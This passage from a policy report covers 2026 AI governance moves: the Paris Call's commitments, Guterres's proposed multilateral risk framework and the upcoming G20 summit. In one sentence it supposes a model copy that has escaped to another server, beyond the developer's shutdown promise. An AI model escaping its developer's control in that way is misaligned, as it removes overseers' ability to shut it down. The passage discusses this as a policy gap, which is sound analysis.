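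The signatories promised common methods for evaluating models, reports on serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They named loss of control but not autonomous weapons. Developers also promised ways to "shut down model operations within their control". This is much weaker than the Global Call's termination principle. A copy that had escaped to someone else's server would no longer be within the developer's control, so the promise would not cover the case the campaign fears most. The French Center for AI Safety, which started the Global Call, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

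On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted them to develop it within a year, with independent oversight. Even if they meet his timetable, the framework will arrive almost a year after the Global Call's deadline. He listed testing, safeguards, transparency and help for poorer countries as elements of the framework, but no prohibitions. At the same summit he repeated his support for banning autonomous weapons, but for advanced AI he asked only for risk management.

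Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for either treaty. The last major meeting on the campaign's list before its deadline is the G20 summit, which the United States will host in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
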